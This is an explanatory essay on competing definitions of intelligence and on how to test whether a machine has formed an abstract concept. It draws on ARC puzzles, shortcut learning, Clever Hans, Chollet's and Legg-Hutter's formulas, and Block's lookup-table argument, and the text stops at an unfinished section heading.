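# Intelligence as solving new problems with abstract concepts, and how to tell whether a machine has formed a concept

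## The question and the terms it needs

One view is that intelligence consists of using abstract concepts to solve new problems. A concept is a mental or internal representation of a kind (bridge), a property (red) or a relation (inside) that its owner can apply to new cases and combine with other concepts. Defining intelligence by abstract thinking or by solving new problems is an old idea. The earlier definitions that Legg and Hutter collected in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) include "the ability to carry on abstract thinking" and the capacity to meet novel situations with new responses. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed forming "abstractions and concepts" among the things machines should learn to do. Rival definitions omit concepts and measure intelligence only by success or speed of learning.

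Abstract concepts help with new problems because abstraction keeps the structure that cases share and discards their surface details. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the concept of a bridge as an example in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She points out that people who learned the word from spans over rivers easily understand ant bridges, bridge loans and the bridge of a song. In each case, roughly, something joins two sides across a gap, even without steel or water. A new problem differs from old ones on the surface, more or less by definition, so whatever helps solve it has to still apply when the surface details change.

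Legg and Hutter objected that the older definition shifts the problem of defining intelligence to the problem of defining abstract thinking. It also makes testing harder, because if intelligence depends on how a machine reaches an answer, an examiner can't judge it from the answers alone. A conference talk posted in January 2026 is titled *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* Its abstract notes that scientists have long had to ask the same question about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries.

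### A puzzle with more than one solution

Much of the recent argument concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid, called the test grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with ten possible colours. Chollet meant the puzzles to require no schooling, only knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood: that the world divides into objects, that some quantities are larger than others, and that shapes can be symmetrical or contain one another.

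An invented puzzle of this kind has three demonstrations. Each input grid has a grey rectangular frame with one small object inside it and a larger object outside. In each output grid, the object inside is still there, and everything else, including the frame, has turned black. The object inside happens to be red each time, and the ones outside are green or yellow.

The puzzle's author intended the rule "keep what is inside", but "keep what is red" fits the demonstrations just as well. The redness is an accidental regularity, a pattern that holds in the examples but is not the structure the task is about. A solver's answer reveals which rule it followed only if the two rules give different outputs on the test grid.

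| Rule | Fits the demonstrations? | Answer when the test grid has red inside, green outside | Answer when the test grid has small blue inside, large red outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what is inside the frame | Yes | The red object | The blue object |
| Keep what is red | Yes | The red object | The red object |
| Keep what is both red and inside | Yes | The red object | Nothing |
| Keep the smallest object | Yes | The red object | The blue object |

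A test grid rules out only the rival rules it was designed to exclude. A correct answer on the first grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. The second grid is more informative because it separates colour from position. But it doesn't separate position from size, so a solver could keep the blue object because of its size, without having any concept of insideness.

Keeping the red object on the second grid is also reasonable, because ARC puzzles assume that solvers prefer the simplest rule that fits, and "keep what is red" is at least as simple as "keep what is inside". The puzzle's author should have varied the colour. The red answer shows that the solver did not use the concept of being inside here, but it may well have the concept and use it on the next puzzle.

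For this reason Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote a set of easier puzzles grouped under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids. A shortcut that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on all thirty grids for a concept, though they acknowledge that a few of the puzzles can be solved by copying the input.

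The standard format for giving these puzzles to machines replaces each colour with a digit, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 5 for grey. A row that crosses the frame might read 0 5 2 5 0. The digits are arbitrary labels, but unlike colours they can be sorted and compared by size. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked several AI models to state the rule they had found along with their answer. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the row. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 instead said to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the correct answer, but it doesn't use the concept of a middle.

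### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of getting right answers that relies on an accidental regularity. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) constructed an example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network (a kind of program explained below) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

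Ordinary testing would have missed this. Machine learning researchers usually collect examples, split them at random, train a program on one part and test it on the rest. This exposes a program that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same accidental pattern in both parts. In the star and moon pictures, shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) all predicted the answer, so testing on more pictures from the same source, however many, could not have shown which of the three the network was using. The rule a program learns also depends on its design as well as its examples. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, another common design, could not have taken the location shortcut at all.

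The same thing happens by accident in serious applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was among that hospital's patients.

Whether a regularity counts as accidental depends on someone's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The location rule would be good enough for a user who only wanted to sort pictures laid out in the original way. It becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the network can recognize a star.

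### Clever Hans

The best-known case of right answers reached by the wrong method is that of Clever Hans, a horse who was famous in Germany in 1904 for doing sums, reading and telling the time by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 experts examined him and found no trickery, as Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* recounts. The experts were right that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating.

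The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then repeated the performances with a questioner who did not know the answer. In *Clever Hans*, he reports that the horse tapped out written numerals correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear without telling the other, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the numbers.

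Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. While wearing them, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could still see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. Because he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort cannot explain the failures. Pfungst eventually saw the signal. After asking a question, the questioner would lean forward very slightly, and Hans would start tapping. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head would jerk up a little, and Hans would stop. The questioners did not know that they were doing this.

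In every ordinary performance, "stop at the sum" and "stop when the questioner's head comes up" gave the same number of taps, just as "inside" and "red" pick out the same object in the three demonstrations. A questioner who doesn't know the answer separates the two rules, as a blue object in the frame separates "inside" from "red". The commission ruled out fraud, but that was only one of the alternatives to the explanation that the horse could do arithmetic.

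Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. An earlier round of trials used blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists describe the trouble with Hans as a gap between performance, the observed score on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Hans had a high score at arithmetic and no arithmetic. (He was very good at reading people, which nobody had thought to test.)

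A test-taker can also have an ability and still score badly. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that babies under about nine months do not understand that a hidden object still exists, because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers think the babies do understand, but may forget the toy too quickly or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to search. Mitchell uses this example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture she gave in December 2025, to warn against reading a low score as a missing ability. ARC's strict marking makes that mistake easy, because a solver that has understood "keep what is inside" but returns a grid one row too short gets the same score as a solver that has understood nothing.

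### The machines

Nearly all the machines discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), Mitchell compares the layers to the floors of a tall building. Data enter at the bottom. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers call a pattern of activations a representation when it stands for something, such as an object's colour, and later layers can compute with it.

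A network's rules come from training, not from a programmer. A separate procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the wanted output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The error depends only on the outputs, so if colour and position always vary together in the training examples, training has no basis for favouring a network that computes insideness over one that computes redness.

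A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. Current language models are mostly transformers, a design in which each token has its own vector at every layer. Components called attention heads move information between these vectors. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. In a grid written out as digits, a head could in principle bring information about the frame to the position of a cell inside it. Each layer has many heads, and each may learn a different function during training.

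Reasoning models are language models whose further training leads them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often set the reasoning effort, a budget of tokens for those steps. Beger and colleagues, for instance, gave two of the models they tested 16,000 tokens per puzzle. Reasoning models have now passed the average human score on the original ARC puzzles.

Higher scores do not remove a difficulty that Mitchell described to VentureBeat when GPT-3 was the current model. People understand "plus" as a function that combines any two numbers, she said, whereas GPT-3 got simple sums mostly right but made unhumanlike mistakes when the wording of the question changed. She took this as a sign that the model was using some other mechanism. The example is dated, and it was never conclusive, since people who understand addition also make mistakes. She also made a more general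 point about method, saying "I don't think we really know how to determine" whether a language model has a robust humanlike concept. That problem remains however well the model adds. A model that never made a mistake would be harder to assess, because there would be no odd errors like GPT-3's to suggest a different mechanism.

Researchers have one advantage over Pfungst, who could change only what the horse saw and heard. If they have access to a network's weights, they can record every activation and overwrite any of them. But the activations are not labelled "inside" or "red", and working out what they represent raises the question about concepts again, this time about the network's internals.

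## Competing definitions of intelligence

In 1986 the psychologists Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen prominent colleagues to define intelligence, and each gave a somewhat different answer. Chollet, who describes the survey in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), finds that nearly every definition includes both skill at particular tasks and the ability to learn new ones. Much of the disagreement is about which of these to measure. Some researchers also want to know what happens inside a system when it succeeds at a task.

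### Intelligence as what the tests measure

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, starts from test scores. Alfred Binet's test of 1905, the first modern one, had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The logician Yuri Gurevich, in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), quotes the psychologist Richard Haier, who calls this the most replicated finding in all of psychology. Charles Spearman explained it by a single underlying ability, the general factor or g.

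Raymond Cattell distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Vocabulary tests mostly measure crystallised intelligence, while Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that continues a pattern, mostly measure fluid intelligence. The dominant theory today, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, includes both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as a hierarchy with g at the top, then 16 broad abilities, including fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence, short-term memory and processing speed, and then more than 80 narrow abilities.

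Scores on intelligence tests are stable over time and predict how well people will do at school, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *Universal Intelligence*, although they want a different measure for machines. The concept of fluid intelligence is also close to the view that intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, and Chollet deliberately kept ARC's format similar to that of intelligence tests.

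IQ tests assume a human test-taker. A person who solves Raven's matrices is using an ability that also helps with other tasks, because nobody is born with a special skill for matrices. A computer could instead have a separate program for each type of question, such as shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. Legg and Hutter point out that such a machine might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless outside the test. The correlations behind g were found in people, so they give no reason to expect that a machine good at matrices will be good at anything else. IQ is also a rank within a human population, which makes it an awkward scale for machines that may be thousands of times better than one another.

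Bringsjord and Schimanski, who proposed Psychometric AI, replied with a stricter definition, under which a machine is intelligent if it excels at all established, validated tests. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. This definition would exclude a machine with only one or two narrow skills. But once the list of tests can grow, someone has to decide what belongs on it, and the established tests no longer settle whether a machine is intelligent.

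### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that could apply to a dog, a fly or a chatbot. They condensed the definitions they had collected into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The agent, π, is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The two take turns. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose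 computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think that preferring the simplest explanation is part of being intelligent. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the data, as "inside" and "red" did in the framed-object puzzle. An agent that favors simple explanations will, on average, get more reward under these weights.

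The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation will usually beat one that acts at random. But it does badly in an environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the previous one, because it doesn't remember its last action. An agent with a slightly longer memory can do well there too. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low score because chess is just one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. It couldn't even play checkers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

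No one can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require knowing which program is the shortest one for the job. Every shorter program would have to be ruled out, and there is no general method for telling whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition, since mathematicians also define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time.

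The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. Switching machines can lengthen or shorten the programs by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference is harmless in many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but here program length appears in an exponent, so a 20-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

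In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, the latter a co-author of the definition, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weights. For any computable policy, even always pressing the left button, there is a trap environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter prove that some choice of weights that the theory allows gives this trap almost all the weight. If all the normal environments together get 1% of the trap's weight, an agent that presses the right button on its first turn can expect less than 1% of the possible reward, while the left-button agent gets close to the best score available. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal under the original weights, can score near the bottom under the new ones. They conclude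 that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents when switching only between simple machines. The 2015 result doesn't refute this, since a machine that gives the most weight to an elaborate trap environment would probably not count as simple. But it means the formula doesn't give a definite measure of intelligence until someone specifies which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter saw no solution yet.

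### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance, whether on one task or on infinitely many, because a developer can get a high score on any known task by building in more knowledge or supplying more practice data. People treat skill as a sign of intelligence because humans have to learn their skills. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. Deep Blue's skill came from IBM's engineers, and Chollet would say that the intelligence was theirs. He also rejects a single scale for every possible mind and thinks a useful measure has to start from tasks that matter to humans.

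He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- The scope is the set of tasks that we value and that the system can learn to do well enough.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value we put on reaching it.
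- C is a curriculum, a sequence of examples and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses half the credit.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that training offers and that is still new to the system, divided by the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs the same information ten times, it counts ten times.
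- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. Take the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples, together with the system as it was at the start. GD is the share of the solution that these two leave unexplained. (Chollet's wording has "explained", but his formula measures what is left over.)

Each share is a ratio of Kolmogorov complexities, which Chollet writes as H. For example, generalisation difficulty is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution from the training answer and the initial system, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces it with no input.

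In a made-up example, three systems all reach the same skill, θ = 0.9, on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. The value ω is 1, and each system has only one curriculum.

| System | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty GD | Calculation | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8) | 0.18 |
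| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 / (1.0 + 0) | 0 |

Both learners begin with 20 of the 100 bits. The examples supply another 40, and each learner has to get the last 40 by going beyond the examples. The slow learner absorbs little at a time, so the information still new to it adds up to 180 bits before it finishes. All three systems would get the same mark on an ordinary test.

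Chollet explains generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule gets a third point wrong, because −0.1 is labelled "true", while a longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet takes this to show that a system that keeps only the most compact account of the past is badly prepared for the future, which conflicts with Legg and Hutter's reliance on simplicity. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the short rule would have won if −0.1 had been labelled "false".

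The mathematics has the same weakness as Υ, because its results depend on the choice of programming language. Gurevich considers a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1/100, where the two program lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits. In a different language, every program might be a million bits longer. The ratio would then be 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so one of the easiest possible tasks would become one of the hardest. Even if everyone agreed to use a single language with little built into it, H would still be uncomputable, and Gurevich shows that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it.

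Gurevich doesn't think this defeats Chollet's approach, which in his view never really depended on the formalism. He likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and doubts only that it covers all of intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, was harsher and asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet had said he wanted a definition that would point research in a useful direction, not the one true definition. For that purpose, distinguishing quick learners from slow ones matters more than calculating a precise score.

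### Adaptation when knowledge and resources run short

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, reaches a similar definition without using information theory. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has to deal with problems without enough knowledge, time, or computing power to work everything out, and it has to use its experience to get better at this. AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so its perfect score doesn't show intelligence by this definition.

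*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that ability changes, S′(t). An ordinary program returns to the same state after every run, so S is constant and S′ is zero. In standard machine learning, S rises during training and then levels off. In a system that never stops adapting, S′ stays above zero. Wang calls S skill and says that S′ is closer to what people mean by intelligence. In people, the two go together because everyone starts life with roughly similar abilities, so someone who knows more at twenty has probably learned faster. Computers can start with any level of ability, so one cannot infer S′ from a high S.

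This fits the ordinary judgment that a bright six-year-old is more intelligent than an encyclopaedia. Wang also appeals to IQ, which was originally mental age divided by actual age and so looks like a rate of learning. That part of the argument is out of date because, as *Universal Intelligence* notes, mental age has been discredited and modern IQ scores only place a person within a distribution.

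Measuring S′ is a harder problem, since it requires a scale for S, which in turn requires tasks. A rise from 50% to 60% on easy puzzles may take less learning than a rise from 90% to 92%, and a system with unfamiliar senses may look stupid only because the tasks don't suit it. Wang accepts most of this. He thinks that each test provides some evidence but none is conclusive, that many pairs of systems can't be definitely ranked, and that systems built to different definitions of intelligence aren't comparable at all. He largely agrees with Chollet's definition but finds ARC too specific because it is entirely visual.

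### Concepts and analogies

The definitions so far concern how to score a system on new problems. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, once his doctoral student, are more interested in how anyone solves a new problem. They think people do it by forming concepts and extending them by analogy, and they regard this as the core of intelligence.

Hofstadter and Mitchell used letter puzzles to study how a concept stretches to fit a new case. If abc changes to abd, what should iijjkk change to? The rule "change the last letter to d" gives iijjkd, and the rule "move the last letter one step along the alphabet" gives iijjkl. Many people answer iijjll instead. They treat each pair as a unit that plays the same part as a single letter in abc, so their idea of the last item stretches from a letter to a group of letters. The string xyz needs a bigger stretch, because no letter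 comes after z. One admired answer is wyz. Since abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, this answer reverses the rule and moves the first letter back one step instead of moving the last letter forward. Hofstadter and Mitchell's program, Copycat, found this answer on some of its runs.

The view is appealing because it explains why intelligence has no obvious boundary. For example, no one could have listed in advance everything people now call a bridge.

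This definition is much harder to turn into a measurement. Someone who treats the alphabet as a circle will answer xya, and the puzzle allows this. If judges prefer wyz because it seems deeper to them, the test partly measures agreement with the judges. Mitchell's later work suggests avoiding this problem by testing each concept many times, as ConceptARC does, instead of relying on single clever answers.

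Another objection is that the definition is parochial. If a machine could solve every new problem that people solve, without using anything like a concept, it would seem petty to call it unintelligent. A defender of Hofstadter and Mitchell can answer that there may be no way to do this. A mechanism that keeps working however much the surface details change must be responding to the structure that the cases share, and it is hard to say what more having a concept would require. This reply works only if the range of problems is open-ended, because a machine could, at least in principle, handle any fixed range without concepts, however large the range.

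### Breadth of performance

Most recent arguments about machine intelligence use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Definitions of AGI usually set a level of performance across many fields without specifying how the machine must reach it. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, does this explicitly. It grades systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they perform compared with skilled adults.

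*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten components taken from CHC theory in psychometrics, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory. Each component contributes up to 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

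Psychologists drew up the list before the debate about language models began, so a developer cannot claim success by counting only the abilities its model has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this strongly in the definition's favour. The paper adds that breadth in this sense means covering many domains and doesn't require a system to cope with conditions unlike those it has met before. On-the-spot reasoning, the component closest to fluid intelligence, is worth a tenth of the total, so a system could score 90% without it.

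Equal weights cause other odd results. Reynolds, in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), imagines an AI that scores 90% for processing speed and zero for long-term memory. It still gets nine points for speed, though he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. This happens because the total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero because of its zero for long-term memory. That seems too harsh, since people with severe amnesia cannot store new memories and we don't conclude that they have no intelligence.

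In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that machines with general intelligence already exist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues say in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that this follows "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the second is gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models meet the lower two, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any people meet it.

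Gary Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them doesn't entail general intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a machine may have reached it in one sense and not in another.

Chen and colleagues give Marcus a good answer when they say that we judge one another in the same way, without examining anyone's brain. But Chollet's remark about chess applies here too. We can infer a person's general ability from an olympiad medal because we know roughly how people come to win medals and how little material a person can practice on in a lifetime. A language model has had vastly more text to learn from, and the medal alone doesn't show how much the model's success depended on that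 text. So the *Nature* argument succeeds if general intelligence means a wide range of achievements, but if it means efficient learning, we also need to know what the model was trained on.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour could never settle whether a machine is intelligent. His target was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. If the test lasts an hour, a person could type only a finite number of conversations in that time. Block imagines programmers who write down every one in which the replies are sensible and store them all in the machine. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints the next line from it.

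The machine passes the test just by finding entries and copying them. If it isn't intelligent, then two systems can behave identically while only one is intelligent, and the difference must lie in how they produce their behaviour.

The same method would work for ARC. A machine that stored the right answer for every possible combination of demonstrations and test grid would solve every puzzle without having the concept of being inside, or any other concept.

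*Universal Intelligence* accepts that a giant lookup table with a high Υ would count as intelligent. Such a table would be able to succeed in a huge range of environments, and Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" how. Their position follows from their mathematics, which defines an agent only as a rule that leads from past events to the next action, so a table and a thinker that always choose the same actions are the same π. They argue similarly that Υ already reflects any understanding that improves performance somewhere, and they see no reason to want understanding that never does.

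A common reply to Block is that the lookup table could not exist. A single 30×30 grid in ten colours has 10^900 possible versions. An ARC puzzle with three demonstrations has seven grids to look up, which makes 10^6300 combinations at full size, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that does well on unfamiliar puzzles must therefore be more compact than a table and use the same machinery for many different cases. This is a reason not to dismiss an actual AI system as a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the machinery contains the right concept. The program that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia was also compact. The reply doesn't refute Block's main point either, because that requires only that a lookup-table machine is conceivable.

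One might also reply that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who had to work out all the sensible answers. Chollet takes a similar view of Deep Blue, and his formula supports it. The table contains the full solution from the start, so P is 1, GD is 0, and the table's intelligence is 0.

Evidence of learning isn't enough to answer Block's argument, because his machine looks up the whole conversation so far, including any lessons the judge has given. Its programmers could store conversations in which the speaker makes beginner's mistakes and then improves, so S′ would look normal from outside. Chollet's and Wang's definitions disqualify the table because everything it would ever need was there from the beginning, but the judge can't see that in the conversation. Both men therefore need to know a system's starting point as well as its behaviour, whereas Hofstadter and Mitchell need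 to know what is happening inside it now.

### A table, a chess engine and a child

The definitions give different results when applied to the same three cases. The first is a lookup table that stores a good response for every test and environment an examiner could try within some fixed length. The second is a chess engine like Deep Blue. The third is a child who has never seen an ARC puzzle before, looks at the three demonstrations with the grey frame, and correctly keeps the object inside.

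| Definition | Complete lookup table | Chess engine | Child solving a first ARC puzzle | Does the definition require concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychometrics | Top marks | Cannot take most of the tests | One right answer on a test of fluid reasoning | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Very high | Very low | Unknown, since this is one environment among infinitely many | No |
| Chollet | Zero | About zero | High on this task, because she needed few examples and little prior knowledge | No |
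| Wang | None, because it lacks no knowledge and never adapts | None, because its skill is fixed | One puzzle shows her skill but not how fast it grows | No |
| Hofstadter and Mitchell | None | Very little, because its knowledge of chess doesn't extend to anything else | Some, if she used the concept of being inside | Yes |
| Breadth of performance | High | Very low | Well below an educated adult | No |

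All six definitions lead to the same conclusion about the chess engine, for different reasons. Newer engines that learn by playing against themselves would rate slightly higher under Chollet's definition because they acquire a skill, but they typically play millions of games to acquire it.

The table is far more intelligent than the child if intelligence is breadth of performance, but far less intelligent by Chollet's formula, even though it would solve more puzzles than she could in a lifetime. Few people would hesitate to say that the child is the intelligent one, which is some evidence that the ordinary idea of intelligence includes more than results. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because intuitions about a machine larger than the universe may be unreliable.

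Only Hofstadter and Mitchell make concepts part of what intelligence is, while the other definitions treat them as at most a means to it. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a concept is valuable only to the extent that it increases reward. ARC presupposes a few basic concepts, but under Chollet's formula a system that learned just as efficiently without them would get the same score. If the child kept the object in the frame only because it was the smallest, then on Hofstadter and Mitchell's view she has not yet shown that she can use the idea of being inside. Under the other definitions her answer still counts as correct, and her method matters only when it makes her do worse.

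## What it takes to have a concept

Judging whether the child used the idea of being inside requires an account of what having such an idea involves. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several accounts, and AI researchers have begun turning them into tests for neural networks.

### Two senses of the word

Cognitive scientists use the word "concept" in two ways, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea explains in *Concepts* (2024). It can mean a single mental representation that refers to something in the world, such as birds, and recurs in every thought about it. It can also mean the information that a person uses to recognise birds and draw conclusions about them. Shea calls the representation a concept and the information a conception.

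Psychologists have mostly studied the information people associate with a concept. They first looked for definitions, such as "unmarried eligible man" for a bachelor, but found good ones for very few concepts. Eleanor Rosch proposed instead that people compare things with a prototype, a set of typical features, which explains why they are slower to classify unusual members of a category, such as penguins among birds. Other researchers found that people also use remembered examples and informal theories. Children say, for instance, that a skunk that comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. Most psychologists now accept that people use prototypes, examples and theories, depending on the occasion. Since people don't rely on any one of these every time they think about birds, it makes more sense to identify the concept with the representation than with the information.

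A mistake in using a concept doesn't necessarily show that the concept is missing. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a faulty conception of it, but her concept still refers to the joint disease, which is why her doctor can correct her. Similarly, a network might have the concept of being inside and still make a mistake about an object that touches the frame.

An internal state can sort things into categories without being a concept. Shea points out that English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds r and l without being able to think about either sound. Many theorists therefore add a further condition, the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can use her concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving to think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji, and that a loves b for any a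 and b of whom she has a concept.

A solver that has the concepts "inside", "remove" and "blue" should therefore be able to follow the rules "remove what is inside" and "turn what is inside blue", even if it has only encountered "keep what is inside". A network that can follow only the original rule has something closer to the ability to recognise the sound r. The constraint allows for combinations that are hard to use, such as Shea's example, "pet fish". The phrase plausibly refers to whatever is both a pet and a fish, but people's idea of a typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which nobody could work out from a typical pet (a dog or cat) and a typical fish (a salmon or trout).

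### Rules that fit the same examples

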